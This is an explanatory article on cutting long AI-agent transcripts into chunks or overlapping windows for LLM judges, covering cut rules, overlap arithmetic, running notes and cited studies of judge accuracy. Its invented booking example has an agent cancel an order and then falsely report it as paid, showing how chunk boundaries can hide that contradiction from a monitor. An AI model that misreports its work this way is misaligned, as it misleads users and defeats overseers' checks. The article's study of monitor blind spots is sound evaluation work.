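# Splitting long transcripts for AI judges: overlapping windows, running notes and where to cut

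## Why are long transcripts cut into pieces, and what can a cut hide?

Companies and research institutes that build or test AI systems often use one language model to grade the work of another. The grading model, or judge, reads a record of what the other system did and gives a yes or no, a number, or a set of marks against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria such as "the agent asked before paying". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) treats judges as one kind of "scanner", its word for any automated method of detecting patterns in logs. Keyword search is another kind.

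Transcripts are longest when the system under review is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, runs in a loop, and decides for itself what to do next. An agent's transcript records, in order, the user's messages, the agent's replies and often its reasoning, every tool call, and the result each tool returned. Each of these entries is a step. A turn runs from one user message to the next, and in agent work it may contain dozens of steps. Some studies count steps differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a thought, an action and the resulting observation into one step, so a 30-step run in its data might be 60 to 90 steps by the count used here.

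### Two reasons for cutting

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages.

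Coding agents can exceed even this. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for the log-analysis library Inspect Scout, says a coding agent and its helper agents often consume tens of millions of tokens in total. The judge probably has less to read, since an agent rereads its history at each model call and the total may include every rereading. Many long-running agents also replace their older history with a summary so they can continue working, which is known as compaction. Inspect Scout by default rebuilds the full conversation across those points, so the judge's input can be longer than anything the agent had in its window. Screenshots add further limits. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, sends runs of hundreds of steps to the judge in a single request, and several models returned errors about payload size, the number of images or the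 context window.

A team can shorten a transcript instead of splitting it. Much of the length comes from tools, and *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, large blocks of structured data, error traces and repeated tool responses as examples. The system it describes trims these by fixed rules until the transcript fits a character limit, while keeping the task definition and the order of steps. Like splitting, trimming can hide evidence the judge needs.

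Long transcripts are also cut because a judge may overlook evidence in a long input, even when everything fits. Dubois and colleagues recommend breaking them up for this reason, since scanners often struggle with long outputs, for example when counting. They connect this with the "lost in the middle" effect, an older finding that models use a relevant document less well when it is in the middle of the input.

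That explanation applies less well to large current models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. But this task is much easier than judging an agent, because one document holds the whole answer and the question specifies what to look for.

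Results on agent runs are worse. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that human annotators had labelled. The best judge named the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. On science runs, the best score was 63.2%, but those runs average 10 steps, compared with about 30 for the other two kinds. The difference in scores could reflect subject as well as length, though they also report that the error is largest on the longest runs within each subject. *DeFA* (2026), a method that traces a failure back through the steps that depend on one another, also does worse on longer runs. On one benchmark it finds the faulty step in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps.

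It is less clear how much of this is due to length itself. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, and tried six methods of finding the decisive error. All six did worse in every longer group of runs than in the shortest group. But accuracy did not fall steadily, and the best method's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. The mix of tasks also differs from group to group, so they do not interpret the pattern as an effect of length. All these low scores also call for caution because when two of the human annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

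Noticing that a run failed is also easier than locating the failure. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, the best judges' F1 scores, which penalise both missed failures and false alarms, were about 88% on computer use and 70% on software engineering. The two kinds of run are about equally long, so length does not explain the difference. A judge that only has to answer pass or fail may therefore suffer less from a long input than one that has to point to the evidence. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) is consistent with this. On the longest quarter of its runs, judges lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at rating individual steps, and the leading models generally lost less than small open ones. It also reports that judges commonly miss small factual mistakes and policy violations surrounded by long text. This kind of miss matters when a spending limit is mentioned only once. Finding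 out whether cutting the transcript fixes any of these problems requires comparing windows directly with whole transcripts.

### Four basic designs

The simplest design gives each judge call one chunk (a contiguous piece of the transcript) and nothing from the other chunks. Inspect Scout does this when a transcript is too long. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that the library sizes each chunk to fit within 80% of the judge model's available context, asks the judge the same question about every chunk, and merges the answers by rule. For a yes-or-no question, the usual rule is to return "yes" if any chunk produced a "yes", and for a numerical score, it is to take the mean.

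Overlapping windows repeat the last few steps of one piece at the start of the next, so a short exchange on the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), a benchmark of food-delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, uses a judge that reads transcripts this way. Each window covers a fixed number of consecutive turns, and neighbouring windows share some of them. A turn here is apparently a single round of interaction, which is smaller than the turn defined above.

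Running notes carry information from one judge call to the next. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, presents STITCH, a method that uses such notes to pick good training data out of agent runs. Each call receives the current chunk and the previous call's summary, then returns scores for the sub-tasks in that chunk and an updated summary. A final call evaluates the whole run from the scored pieces. The transcript can be any length, but when judging later chunks, the judge can't see anything from earlier chunks that the summary left out.

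Pinned text is original wording, usually the task and the user's limits, that the system copies unchanged into every judge call. No model has paraphrased it, so it cannot drift as notes can. But someone has to decide at the outset what to pin, and facts that arise halfway through a run are easy to leave out.

Working systems combine these approaches. *VitaBench* uses overlapping windows and keeps a running record of which rubric items the judge has already found satisfied. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that summarises a run segment by segment, using the task and some preceding steps as context for each summary. It then retrieves the original text of suspicious steps for the final judgment, so that the verdict does not rest on summaries alone.

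### What a cut can hide

In an invented transcript of 120 steps, an agent books travel for a user. At step 3 the user tells the agent to "spend at most 500 yuan and ask before paying". A tool call at step 40 creates an order, and the result at step 41 is "unpaid". At step 88 the agent cancels the order. No step records a payment. At step 104 the agent tells the user that the order is paid and active.

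Which of these steps a judge needs depends on the question. To find out whether a tool call timed out, a judge can read only that call's result. Other questions require reading adjacent steps together. For example, step 40 shows that the agent tried to create an order and step 41 shows the result, and neither is much use alone.

The user's instruction at step 3 is an early constraint, meaning an instruction from near the start that still applies much later. It covers every purchase in the run, although the user may never repeat it. The remaining kind of evidence is tool state, which is whatever earlier tool calls have left true, such as files changed, orders open, identifiers issued and permissions granted. Later steps change tool state, so a judge's information about it can go out of date. For example, there is an unpaid order after step 41 but no live order after step 88. A judge given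 step 41 without step 88 will wrongly treat the order as live.

Independent chunks of 20 steps divide the booking as follows.

| Steps in the chunk | What the chunk contains | What its judge has no way of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | The spending limit and the request to ask first (step 3) | Whether the agent bought anything |
| 21–40 | The call that creates the order (step 40) | The result of the call, and the user's limit |
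| 41–60 | The result "unpaid" (step 41) | Which call produced it |
| 61–80 | Nothing about the order | That an order exists |
| 81–100 | The cancellation (step 88) | What the agent later tells the user |
| 101–120 | The report "paid and active" (step 104) | That the agent had cancelled the order |

A cut can cause false alarms as well as misses. The second cut, between steps 40 and 41, leaves an action at the end of one judge call and its outcome at the start of the next. The CodeArts Model Team warns that fixed-length chunks separate actions from outcomes in this way, and that the evaluator may then invent an explanation or mark the agent down for a fault it did not commit.

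The false report is the more serious loss. The cancellation and the claim are only 16 steps apart, so a 20-step chunk could have held both if the boundaries had fallen elsewhere. With these boundaries, no judge call receives the two together. Each of the six calls can correctly answer that its own chunk contains no contradiction, and a rule that returns "yes" if any call did will return "no". Merging uses only these answers and doesn't recheck the transcript. No choice of boundaries would help with the early constraint, because steps 3 and 104 are too far apart to fit in a 20-step chunk. The last chunk shows that the order is paid, but nothing in it indicates that the user's permission was needed.

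Even a good judge can't detect the problem from steps 101 to 120 alone, because they could read word for word the same in a run where the agent had paid with permission and the order stood. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this situation by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the user's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because those faults left the reply unchanged and the judge's input was therefore identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi's test removes the middle of the run, whereas a cut only sends it to a different call, but the effect is the same for a call that receives no information from neighbouring calls.

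Real runs contain gaps of this size. In the collection by Zhang and colleagues, a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 do. These figures count all the steps after the error, though evidence of it may appear sooner. One of their travel-planning runs resembles the invented booking. Around step 73, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. Later planning and checking kept the wrong figure, even when the budget for food and activities was corrected. A judge whose chunk held only that correction would have seen an agent fix its own mistake.

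Sometimes it is better to leave the transcript whole. Dubois and colleagues built a judge to detect whether agents had refused a task during security tests, and considered chunking the transcripts or stopping at the first refusal. They rejected both because a model may refuse at first and comply later, and their categories distinguished partial refusals from persistent ones. Even an uncut transcript can lack an early constraint. By default, Meridian Labs' library removes system messages, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation, before the judge reads anything. A spending limit written there would be missing from every chunk, including the first.

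## Where should the cuts fall: at token counts, turns or tool calls?

In the invented booking, a cut every 20 steps put the order call at step 40 in one chunk and its result at step 41 in the next. Moving the cut by one step would have kept them together. Existing tools and training methods use at least seven different rules for placing cuts.

| Where the cut falls | What it keeps together | What it tends to separate | Chunk sizes |
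|---|---|---|---|
| After a set number of tokens | Whatever fits | Anything, including a call and its result | Even, except for the last |
| After a set number of steps | Neighbouring steps | A call and its result, if the count falls badly | Even in steps, uneven in tokens |
| At each user message | A request and the work done for it | The work and the user's reaction to it | From a few steps to the whole run |
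| After a completed tool call | A call and its result | A plan and the later actions that follow from it | Fairly even, if each chunk holds many calls |
| Where the subtask changes | Steps towards one goal | Finished work and later claims about it | Uneven |
| Around each sub-agent's work | One agent's conversation | The user's instructions and a helper's actions | Uneven |
| Where the agent compacted its history | What the agent could read at one time | Original messages and later steps that rely on a summary of them | Near the agent's own context limit, except for the last |

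### Counting tokens or steps

Counting tokens makes it easy to keep each chunk within the judge's context window. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs (AISI, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*), splits transcripts this way. Its release notes list automatic segmentation as new in version 0.4.20, of 16 March 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026). The library fills at most 80% of the available context, so a judge with a window of 1 million tokens can receive up to about 800,000 at once. A transcript of 2 million tokens therefore needs three segments, while one of ordinary length stays whole.

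A team worried about overlooked evidence can get shorter segments by setting the library's context window below its actual size. A setting of 100,000 tokens gives segments of at most 80,000.

Meridian Labs describes the limit only in tokens and mentions no rule for keeping a tool call with its result. The last segment can also be very small. If the library fills one segment before starting the next, a transcript of 810,000 tokens leaves 10,000 for the second judge call, which might contain little except the agent's closing report. By default, numerical answers are combined with a plain mean, so those 10,000 tokens would count as much towards the score as the other 800,000.

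The judge also gets little warning that it is reading a fragment. The default prompt in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* introduces every segment as "an LLM transcript". Message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so a first message numbered 412 is a clue. But the default prompt doesn't tell the judge how to interpret a tool result whose call is in an earlier segment. A team can add that instruction in a custom template.

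Counting steps is convenient for looking at one moment in a run. Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research lab Transluce, lets analysts select messages by position. The examples in Transluce's *Reading Steps* include the last five messages and a window of three messages on either side of a known error. Dubois and colleagues suggest a similar window of five turns on each side for people reading transcripts by hand. Step counts work less well for a full pass through a transcript, because twenty chat messages and twenty web pages differ greatly in length.

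Cutting after a fixed number of steps can also separate a tool call from its result. As long as calls and results alternate, a 20-step chunk that starts with a call ends with a result. One extra message shifts everything after it by one place, so each later cut falls between a call and its result until another extra message restores the alignment.

### Cutting at user messages

A user message is a natural place to cut, because the agent has usually finished one piece of work and is about to start another. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which trains a model to score agents' work, starts each segment with a user message and ends it with the action the agent uses to declare the job finished. The judge gets the request and everything the agent did about it, including tool calls and their results.

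The judge doesn't see the user's reaction to the work in a segment. Follow-up messages often correct earlier work, and a complaint such as "that's the wrong hotel" opens the next segment, separated from the booking it is about. Copying the next user message onto the end of each segment would fix this. Later segments also lack constraints the user stated in earlier turns.

Turns vary greatly in length. A user who types "yes" may start a turn of three steps, while an agent that works alone for 500 steps after one instruction produces a single turn, which a rule that cuts only between turns would leave whole. Long turns therefore need a second rule, such as the one used by the coding agent Pi. Pi cuts its history to compact it rather than to judge it, but it also has to avoid separating tool calls from their results. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, the agent works backwards from the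 newest message until it has about 20,000 tokens to keep, and normally cuts at a user message. If one turn is longer than that, Pi cuts inside it, at one of the agent's own messages. It never starts the kept part with a tool result. A judging system could also cut at user messages where possible and at agent messages within long turns, but it would work forwards and keep every piece.

### Keeping calls with their results

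A cut is safe if it doesn't separate a tool call from its result. A program can find safe places to cut without understanding the task by keeping a list of open calls. It adds each call's identifier when the agent makes the call and removes it when the result arrives. A cut is safe whenever the list is empty. Logs often contain these identifiers, and since January 2026 Inspect Scout has had a helper function that uses them to find the agent message each call came from.

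The list of open requests matters most when an agent issues several calls at once. Suppose it asks for flight, hotel and train prices at steps 21, 22 and 23, and the results arrive at steps 24, 26 and 29. A rule that allowed a cut after any result would allow one after step 24, while two requests were still open. The list becomes empty only at step 29.

Docent uses message types to decide where it can cut a transcript. The code in Transluce's *Transcript* groups messages into "units of action". A new unit starts at a user message, or at an agent message that follows a tool result, and tool results join whichever unit is in progress. Docent then packs whole units into pieces below a token limit. This keeps several results with their calls if they follow immediately. But if the user interrupts while a tool is running, the user's message starts a new unit, and the late result joins that unit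 instead of the one containing its call. The same happens if the agent writes a message between two results.

A command that runs tests in the background may not return its result for 60 steps, and the transcript can't be safely cut during that time. Some tools avoid this by immediately returning a message such as "job 7 started", which closes the call, and the agent asks for the outcome later in a separate call. A cut between the two calls then keeps each with its result, though a chunk with only the second call doesn't show what job 7 was.

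Other calls never return a result because the run crashed or reached a limit. When a model reaches its length limit partway through a reply that contains tool calls, Pi keeps artificial "failed" results for those calls in the history. A judging system can fill gaps in a similar way, but it should label the results it adds as its own. Otherwise the judge may blame the agent for a failure that no tool reported.

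A single tool result, such as a complete log file, can be longer than the whole window, and then no choice of boundary helps. Transluce puts a unit this long in its own piece, without the transcript metadata that the other pieces repeat, and truncates the text if it still doesn't fit. Pi shortens every tool result to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, before asking a model for a summary, and adds a marker showing how many characters it removed.

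That marker is worth copying because it lets a judge tell whether a result has been shortened. But a fixed limit can still remove evidence. If the order record in the booking began with pages of fare rules and ended with "unpaid", the limit would cut off the one word the judge needed. Splitting the result across several chunks keeps all of it but requires more judge calls. Each chunk should begin with a copy of the tool call so that its judge knows where the text came from.

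### The STITCH rule

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* gives a formula for safe cutting, as part of its STITCH method of selecting training data. It numbers the steps of a transcript s₁, s₂ and so on. A safety function σ(sₜ) equals 1 if the transcript can be cut at step t and 0 if it can't. The examples of safe points are after a tool result and on receiving a new user instruction. While a tool is still running, the function is 0. Two further settings, Lmin and Lmax, are the minimum and maximum lengths of a chunk. If tₖ is the last step of chunk k, and t₀ = 0, then:

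Sₖ = { t > tₖ₋₁ : t − tₖ₋₁ ≥ Lmin and σ(sₜ) = 1 }

tₖ = min( Sₖ ∪ { tₖ₋₁ + Lmax } )

The first line collects the safe points at least Lmin steps after the previous cut. The second cuts at the earliest of them, or at Lmax steps if the chunk reaches that length first. The final chunk ends where the transcript does, so it may be shorter than Lmin.

For example, suppose chunks must be 8 to 15 steps long and the safe points come after steps 4, 9, 11 and 17. The first cut has to fall between steps 8 and 15. Steps 9 and 11 both qualify, and the formula gives 9. The second cut then has to fall between steps 17 and 24, so it falls at 17. The chunks are steps 1–9 and 10–17.

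The formula takes the first safe point past the minimum, so chunks stay close to the minimum length. If calls return promptly, there may be a safe point every two steps. A 120-step run then yields 15 chunks of 8 steps, and the maximum has no effect. Taking the last safe point before the maximum would give nine chunks, and in the worked example it would move the first cut from step 9 to step 11. Short chunks may suit STITCH, which scores the separate sub-tasks in a run, but a judge looking for contradictions needs longer ones.

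The forced cut at the maximum length can still split a call from its result. After a cut at step 17, the next has to fall between steps 25 and 32. If the agent makes a call at step 24 and the result arrives at step 33, every cut in that range separates them, and the formula cuts at 32. The CodeArts Model Team describes a σ of 0 as strictly prohibiting a split, but the formula still allows one when a chunk reaches its maximum length. It would be better to cut after step 23, just before the call, provided that no other call is open. That chunk would have only six steps, which is below the minimum, but this does less harm than separating a call from its result.

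Both limits count steps, so they can't guarantee that a chunk fits the context window. One enormous tool result can overfill a chunk of 15 steps or fewer, so a token limit is also needed. Each chunk includes the step at which the cut falls, so if σ marks a user's message as safe, that message can end one chunk while the work the user asked for begins the next. Marking the step before the message instead avoids this.

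The evidence for STITCH comes from training models on the agent runs it chose and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks based on real GitHub issues. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 26.6% of the tasks before this training, 34.4% after training on data from ordinary filtering, which keeps successful runs, and 43.4% after training on data from STITCH. Larger models gained less. GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion parameters, went from 66.8% to 68.4% with STITCH and fell to 64.8% with ordinary filtering.

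These results come from the whole pipeline and don't isolate the effect of the boundary rule. A statistical model discards weak runs before chunking. A judge then scores the pieces using running notes, and only the text it rates as valuable counts in training. The team doesn't report a version that changes only the boundary rule to fixed-length cuts, so the rule's share of the gain is unknown and could be zero. Keeping tool calls with their results is still sensible, because the check takes almost no effort and removes a plausible cause of false alarms.

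### Cutting where the subtask changes

Cuts can also follow changes in what the agent is doing. *HISR* (2026), a method for rewarding agents during training, uses a model to divide each run where the agent's aim or strategy changes, or where something significant happens. In simulated household tasks, a new segment might start when the agent stops searching for an object and begins to handle it. A segment may contain one exchange or several, and the prompt generally calls for many short segments rather than a few long ones.

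*StepWiser* (2025) uses similar rules to split a model's written reasoning. Each chunk serves one purpose, and a new chunk begins when, for example, the model turns from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. These rules are for reasoning without tools, so a system that applied them to agent transcripts would also need to check for open tool calls.

Dividing by subtask suits questions about one stage of a run, such as planning, execution or reporting, which are the examples Dubois and colleagues give. It works poorly for checking a final report. In the booking example, cancelling the order and reporting to the user are different subtasks, so even a model that identified the subtasks perfectly would probably put a boundary somewhere between steps 88 and 104, separating the cancellation from the false report.

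A model has to read the transcript to find the subtasks, but the transcript is being cut because it is too long to read reliably. Zhang and colleagues therefore first divide it in a way that needs no understanding of the whole. One call summarises each block of consecutive steps, and explicit "pass" or "fail" messages in the log can help to place the boundaries. Another call groups neighbouring summaries that serve the same subgoal, without moving the original cuts, and a last call identifies the decisive error. With m blocks, this takes m + 2 calls, so a run of 156 steps, the average in their collection, would need ten calls if the blocks were 20 steps long.

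In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), the agent marks the boundaries as it works by stating which explanation of its situation it currently accepts. No model has to find the boundaries afterwards, and nobody has to define milestones for each new environment. But the method can't divide existing transcripts that lack these statements. It is also a method for training agents, and using it for judging would let the agent under review influence which of its steps the judge reads together.

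### Sub-agents and compacted histories

The log already has some boundaries, because an agent may hand parts of its work to helper agents, each with its own conversation. Inspect Scout can put the judge's question to each conversation separately. It covers all levels of helpers by default, but a depth of 1 limits it to the main agent, and a depth of 2 adds the helpers that report directly to it. Meridian Labs changed how the library counts these levels in version 0.4.31 (6 May 2026), so an older configuration may now cover a different set of agents. If one conversation is too long for the judge, the 80% rule applies within it.

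Splitting the transcript by agent keeps each agent's work in one place, even when several helpers run at the same time, but it can separate the user's instructions from the actions they govern. Suppose the main agent in the booking delegates payment to a helper without mentioning the 500-yuan limit. The helper's conversation then shows a normal purchase, and the main conversation shows only what the helper reported back. Problems with shared tool state are also hard to find, because two helpers may overwrite the same file while each conversation looks orderly by itself.

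Meridian Labs also leaves out helpers that make a single reply under a different system message, such as a command checker. This leaves less to read, but a judge may need those replies to decide whether the agent had permission for something.

Compaction also leaves boundaries where a transcript can be cut. AISI's *Compaction* describes how this works in Inspect, the evaluation platform that Scout is built on. By default, compaction starts when the agent's input reaches 90% of the model's context window, and Inspect keeps all the original messages. Scout rebuilds the full conversation for the judge by default, but a team can instead give the judge only the stretch after the last compaction, or the last N stretches. A lower-level function returns each stretch separately.

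Cutting where compaction happened shows the judge roughly what the agent had in view, which helps establish whether the agent ignored the spending limit or had lost it through compaction. But the length of each stretch depends on the agent's window and may not suit the judge. If both models have windows of 200,000 tokens, compaction starts at about 180,000. Scout's segment limit is at most 160,000, so it may have to split the stretch again.

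Giving the judge only the last stretch is risky when the verdict depends on tool state. If a model has summarised the earlier history, the judge learns of the cancellation at step 88 only if the summary includes it. By default, the agent's own model writes this summary, so the judge would be relying on the account of the model it is judging. Another of AISI's strategies keeps all the tool calls but clears their results, except in the three most recent pairs. A judge that reads this version may find the call that created the order without its result, even though no cut falls between them. Scout's default of rebuilding the full conversation avoids both problems.

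Some logs don't mark compaction. SyFI TraceLab, from the University of Washington, infers it from the size of the agent's input at each step. The input must fall by at least 64,000 tokens, from at least 75% of the session's maximum. It must then stay below 75% of its size before the fall for the next three steps, which rules out brief dips. In a session that peaked at 180,000 tokens, a fall from 170,000 to 30,000 would count if the input then stayed below 127,500. An agent with a window smaller than 64,000 tokens can't show a fall that large, so a team studying such agents would have to lower the threshold.

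## How much should neighbouring windows overlap?

Every cut separates some steps that belong together, and overlapping windows limit this problem. If each window has w steps and shares its last δ steps with the next, a new window starts every w − δ steps, a distance called the stride.

### The arithmetic

The first window covers w steps, and each later one adds w − δ new steps. For a transcript of N steps, the number of windows, m, is therefore:

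m = (N − δ) / (w − δ), rounded up

Every window after the first repeats δ steps, so the judge reads N + (m − 1)δ steps in total. For a long transcript, this is about w / (w − δ) times the transcript's length. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, write the same factor as 1/(1 − r), where r is the overlap as a fraction of the chunk. A 20% overlap adds 25% to the reading, and a 50% overlap doubles it.

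In return, any run of up to δ + 1 consecutive steps fits entirely within at least one window. The hardest run to keep together starts on the last step before a new window begins. The earlier window contains that step and the next δ steps, for a total of δ + 1. A longer run would be missing its end in the earlier window and its first step in the new one. A tool call followed directly by its result is a run of two steps, so an overlap of one step is enough to keep every such pair together in at least one window.

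In the 120-step booking, windows of 20 steps with an overlap of 5 cover steps 1–20, 16–35, 31–50, 46–65, 61–80, 76–95, 91–110 and 106–120. The judge makes eight calls instead of six and reads 155 steps instead of 120, and any run of up to six consecutive steps fits entirely within at least one window. The third window contains both the order call at step 40 and the result "unpaid" at step 41. But the cancellation at step 88 appears only in the sixth window and the false report at step 104 only in the seventh, so the judge still can't compare them in a single call.

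Two steps more than δ apart may still share a window, depending on where the boundaries fall. If the boundaries fall at random and the steps are d apart, with d between δ and w, the chance is (w − d) / (w − δ). For the cancellation and the report, which are 16 steps apart, an overlap of 5 raises the chance from 20% to 27%, and it takes an overlap of 16 to guarantee that they share a window.

| Window length w | Overlap δ | Judge calls | Steps read | Steps 40 and 41 together? | Steps 88 and 104 together? | Steps 3 and 104 together? |
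|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 120 | No | No | No |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 155 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | 16 | 26 | 520 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40 | 16 | 5 | 184 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 102 | 101 | 19 | 1,938 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An overlap of 16 steps is expensive with 20-step windows, because each call then adds only four new steps. The same overlap costs about a third as much with 40-step windows. So if a judge can read 40 steps as reliably as 20, money is better spent on longer windows than on heavily overlapping short ones.

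Overlap can keep nearby steps together across a cut, but it isn't a practical way to carry an early constraint through a run. The spending limit at step 3 is 101 steps before the false report. To guarantee that both steps share a window, we would need an overlap δ of at least 101 steps and a window length w of at least 102, so each call would cover at least 85% of the transcript. A longer run could need even more overlap, because the limit would still apply to a purchase at step 1,000. Copying step 3 into the seven windows that lack it adds only seven steps of reading.

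### How far apart related steps are

The right overlap depends on how far back a step's evidence usually lies. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) measured something close to this in six collections of agent runs by linking steps that used the same file, database record or other resource.

| Collection | Kind of work | Median distance between linked steps | Longest distance in a typical run | Links of 10 steps or more |
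|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Web browsing | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| SWE-Gym | Coding | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| tau2-bench | Database tools | 3.5 | 6 | 8% |
| OpenHands | Coding | 4 | 40 | 37% |
| tau-bench | Database tools | 14.5 | 22 | 76% |

An overlap of six steps would span every link in at least half of the runs from the first four collections. OpenHands would need an overlap of 40 steps for the same result, even though its median distance is only 4.

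The tau-bench figure is high partly because of the method. The logs don't show which earlier reading of the database an action relied on, so Zhao links each action that changes the database to all the earlier readings. In tau2-bench, a step is linked only to the latest step that produced an identifier it uses. For the coding and web collections, too, only the most recent use of a resource counts, which may make their distances too short. Two steps can also share a file without one relying on the other. Tool results apparently have no separate entry in these graphs, so the distances would be longer under the step count used here.

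*Slipstream* (2026), a method for checking the summaries that agents write when they compact their history, measured how soon a faulty summary affected the agent's behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% of the errors showed within one agent step, 88% within three and 96% within six. Each step includes reasoning and a tool call, so six steps may take up 12 or more entries in a transcript. An overlap of that size could put most faulty summaries in the same window as their first visible effect.

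Some errors take many steps to show. *TrajAudit* (2026) diagnoses failed runs of coding agents, and when it picks the wrong step, the step is too late in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It often picks the point where a flawed plan first has a visible effect. The delay suggests that a judge will often notice a symptom many steps after its cause, although TrajAudit didn't test windows. An overlap of five steps would leave many of those causes in a different window from their symptoms.

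### Errors counted twice

The eight windows of the booking repeat 35 of its 120 steps. If each call counts the agent's mistakes and a program adds up the counts, a mistake at step 18 counts twice and one at step 25 counts once. If mistakes were spread evenly, the total would be about 29% too high. Averages are also skewed, because the repeated steps influence two scores. If the overlap is more than half the window, some steps appear in three or more windows.

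A checklist of items to satisfy is safer against double counting. In *VitaBench*, a satisfied rubric item stays satisfied however many overlapping windows confirm it. A rule that returns "yes" if any window produced a "yes" also avoids double counting, but each extra call is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of windows, independently of one another. On clean runs, six windows would then give a false alarm 11% of the time, eight windows 15%, and the 26 windows needed for an overlap of 16 would give 41%. Neighbouring windows share text, so their mistakes are probably correlated and the real increase may be smaller.

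Judges reading neighbouring windows can also disagree about a step both windows contain. Suppose the user agrees at step 44 that the agent may send a passport number to a hotel, and the agent sends it at step 48. The window covering steps 31–50 contains the permission. The next window starts at step 46, so its judge may report a privacy breach. In other cases, the later window has the missing context. If the agent makes a mistake at step 49 and corrects it at step 53, only the later window contains the correction.

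Overlap also creates more window edges, and any of them can separate a tool call from its result. Six separate chunks have ten edges inside the transcript, while eight overlapping windows have 14. If step 46 is a tool result, the window starting there lacks the call, even though the previous window has both. Overlap guarantees only that a short run of steps appears whole in at least one window. To avoid false alarms from fragments in the others, each window should start and end at a safe cut point, with δ as the minimum overlap.

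Overlap also reduces the new material each call covers. With an overlap of five, every window after the first has 15 new steps. A system that passes notes between calls then has seven handovers in the booking, compared with five when windows don't overlap. With an overlap of 16, it has 25. The system can lose a fact at each handover, so heavy overlap may weaken the notes it is supposed to support.

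### Giving each step one owner

The simplest way to prevent double counting is to have the judge report on each step in only one window. In the booking, it could report on steps 1–20 in the first window, 21–35 in the second, 36–50 in the third and so on. The second window still contains steps 16–20, but its prompt labels them as context and limits the report to later steps. For every step after step 20, the judge can then see at least the five steps before it.

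A judge may ignore that instruction, so a program should discard findings about steps the window doesn't own. A finding that involves two steps, such as a contradiction, can belong to the window that owns the later step. That window always contains both steps if they are no more than δ apart.

This arrangement suits questions about permission or cause, which require looking back. For questions about whether the agent corrected a mistake, the earlier window should use the shared steps at its end to look ahead. The first window would then own steps 1–15, with steps 16–20 as context. A finding about two steps would belong to the window that owns the earlier step.

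Teams can instead let both judges report on the overlap, then merge findings that name the same step and rubric item. This keeps disagreements visible, but it requires every finding to name both. Matching on the step alone would merge two different mistakes made at the same step. Exact matching can also miss duplicates, for example when one judge cites a tool call and the other cites its result. Matching on the identifier that links the call to its result can fix that case.

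When two windows disagree, a model can read both together in another call, with the overlapping steps included only once. In the passport example, the combined text would be steps 31–65, or 35 steps instead of 40. Kim and Koch (2026) do something similar in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* when they search old conversations for evidence. They divide the text into 1,200-character chunks that overlap by 160 characters, and remove the repeated text before a model reads the selected passages.

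A window can also repeat the judge's earlier labels instead of the text. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) has a judge label conversations in batches of 30 turns (apparently single utterances) and gives it the previous five rows of labels with each later batch. This helps the judge label consistently, but an early mistake may affect later labels. Labels in the resulting data do tend to persist from one turn to the next, although the analysis can't show how much of this comes from the conversations and how much from the labels passed between batches.

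### Evidence from judges and chunked readers

No published study appears to have varied the overlap between windows for a transcript judge. The closest evidence from judging is on how many earlier steps a judge should read before assessing the current one. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on coding-agent runs, half of which contained a harmful action. The score is the share of detected harmful runs where the first alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three.

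| Earlier steps given to the judge | Share of detections that were timely | Share of harmful runs detected | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.58 | 510 ms |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 620 ms |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 710 ms |
| All | 0.55 | 0.60 | 850 ms |

Including five earlier steps gave the best result, and Felicia and colleagues attribute the drop with the full history to irrelevant early steps. The differences are small, and each score is based on roughly 370 to 400 detected runs, so sampling error alone could move it by about five percentage points either way. Every condition used the same runs, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

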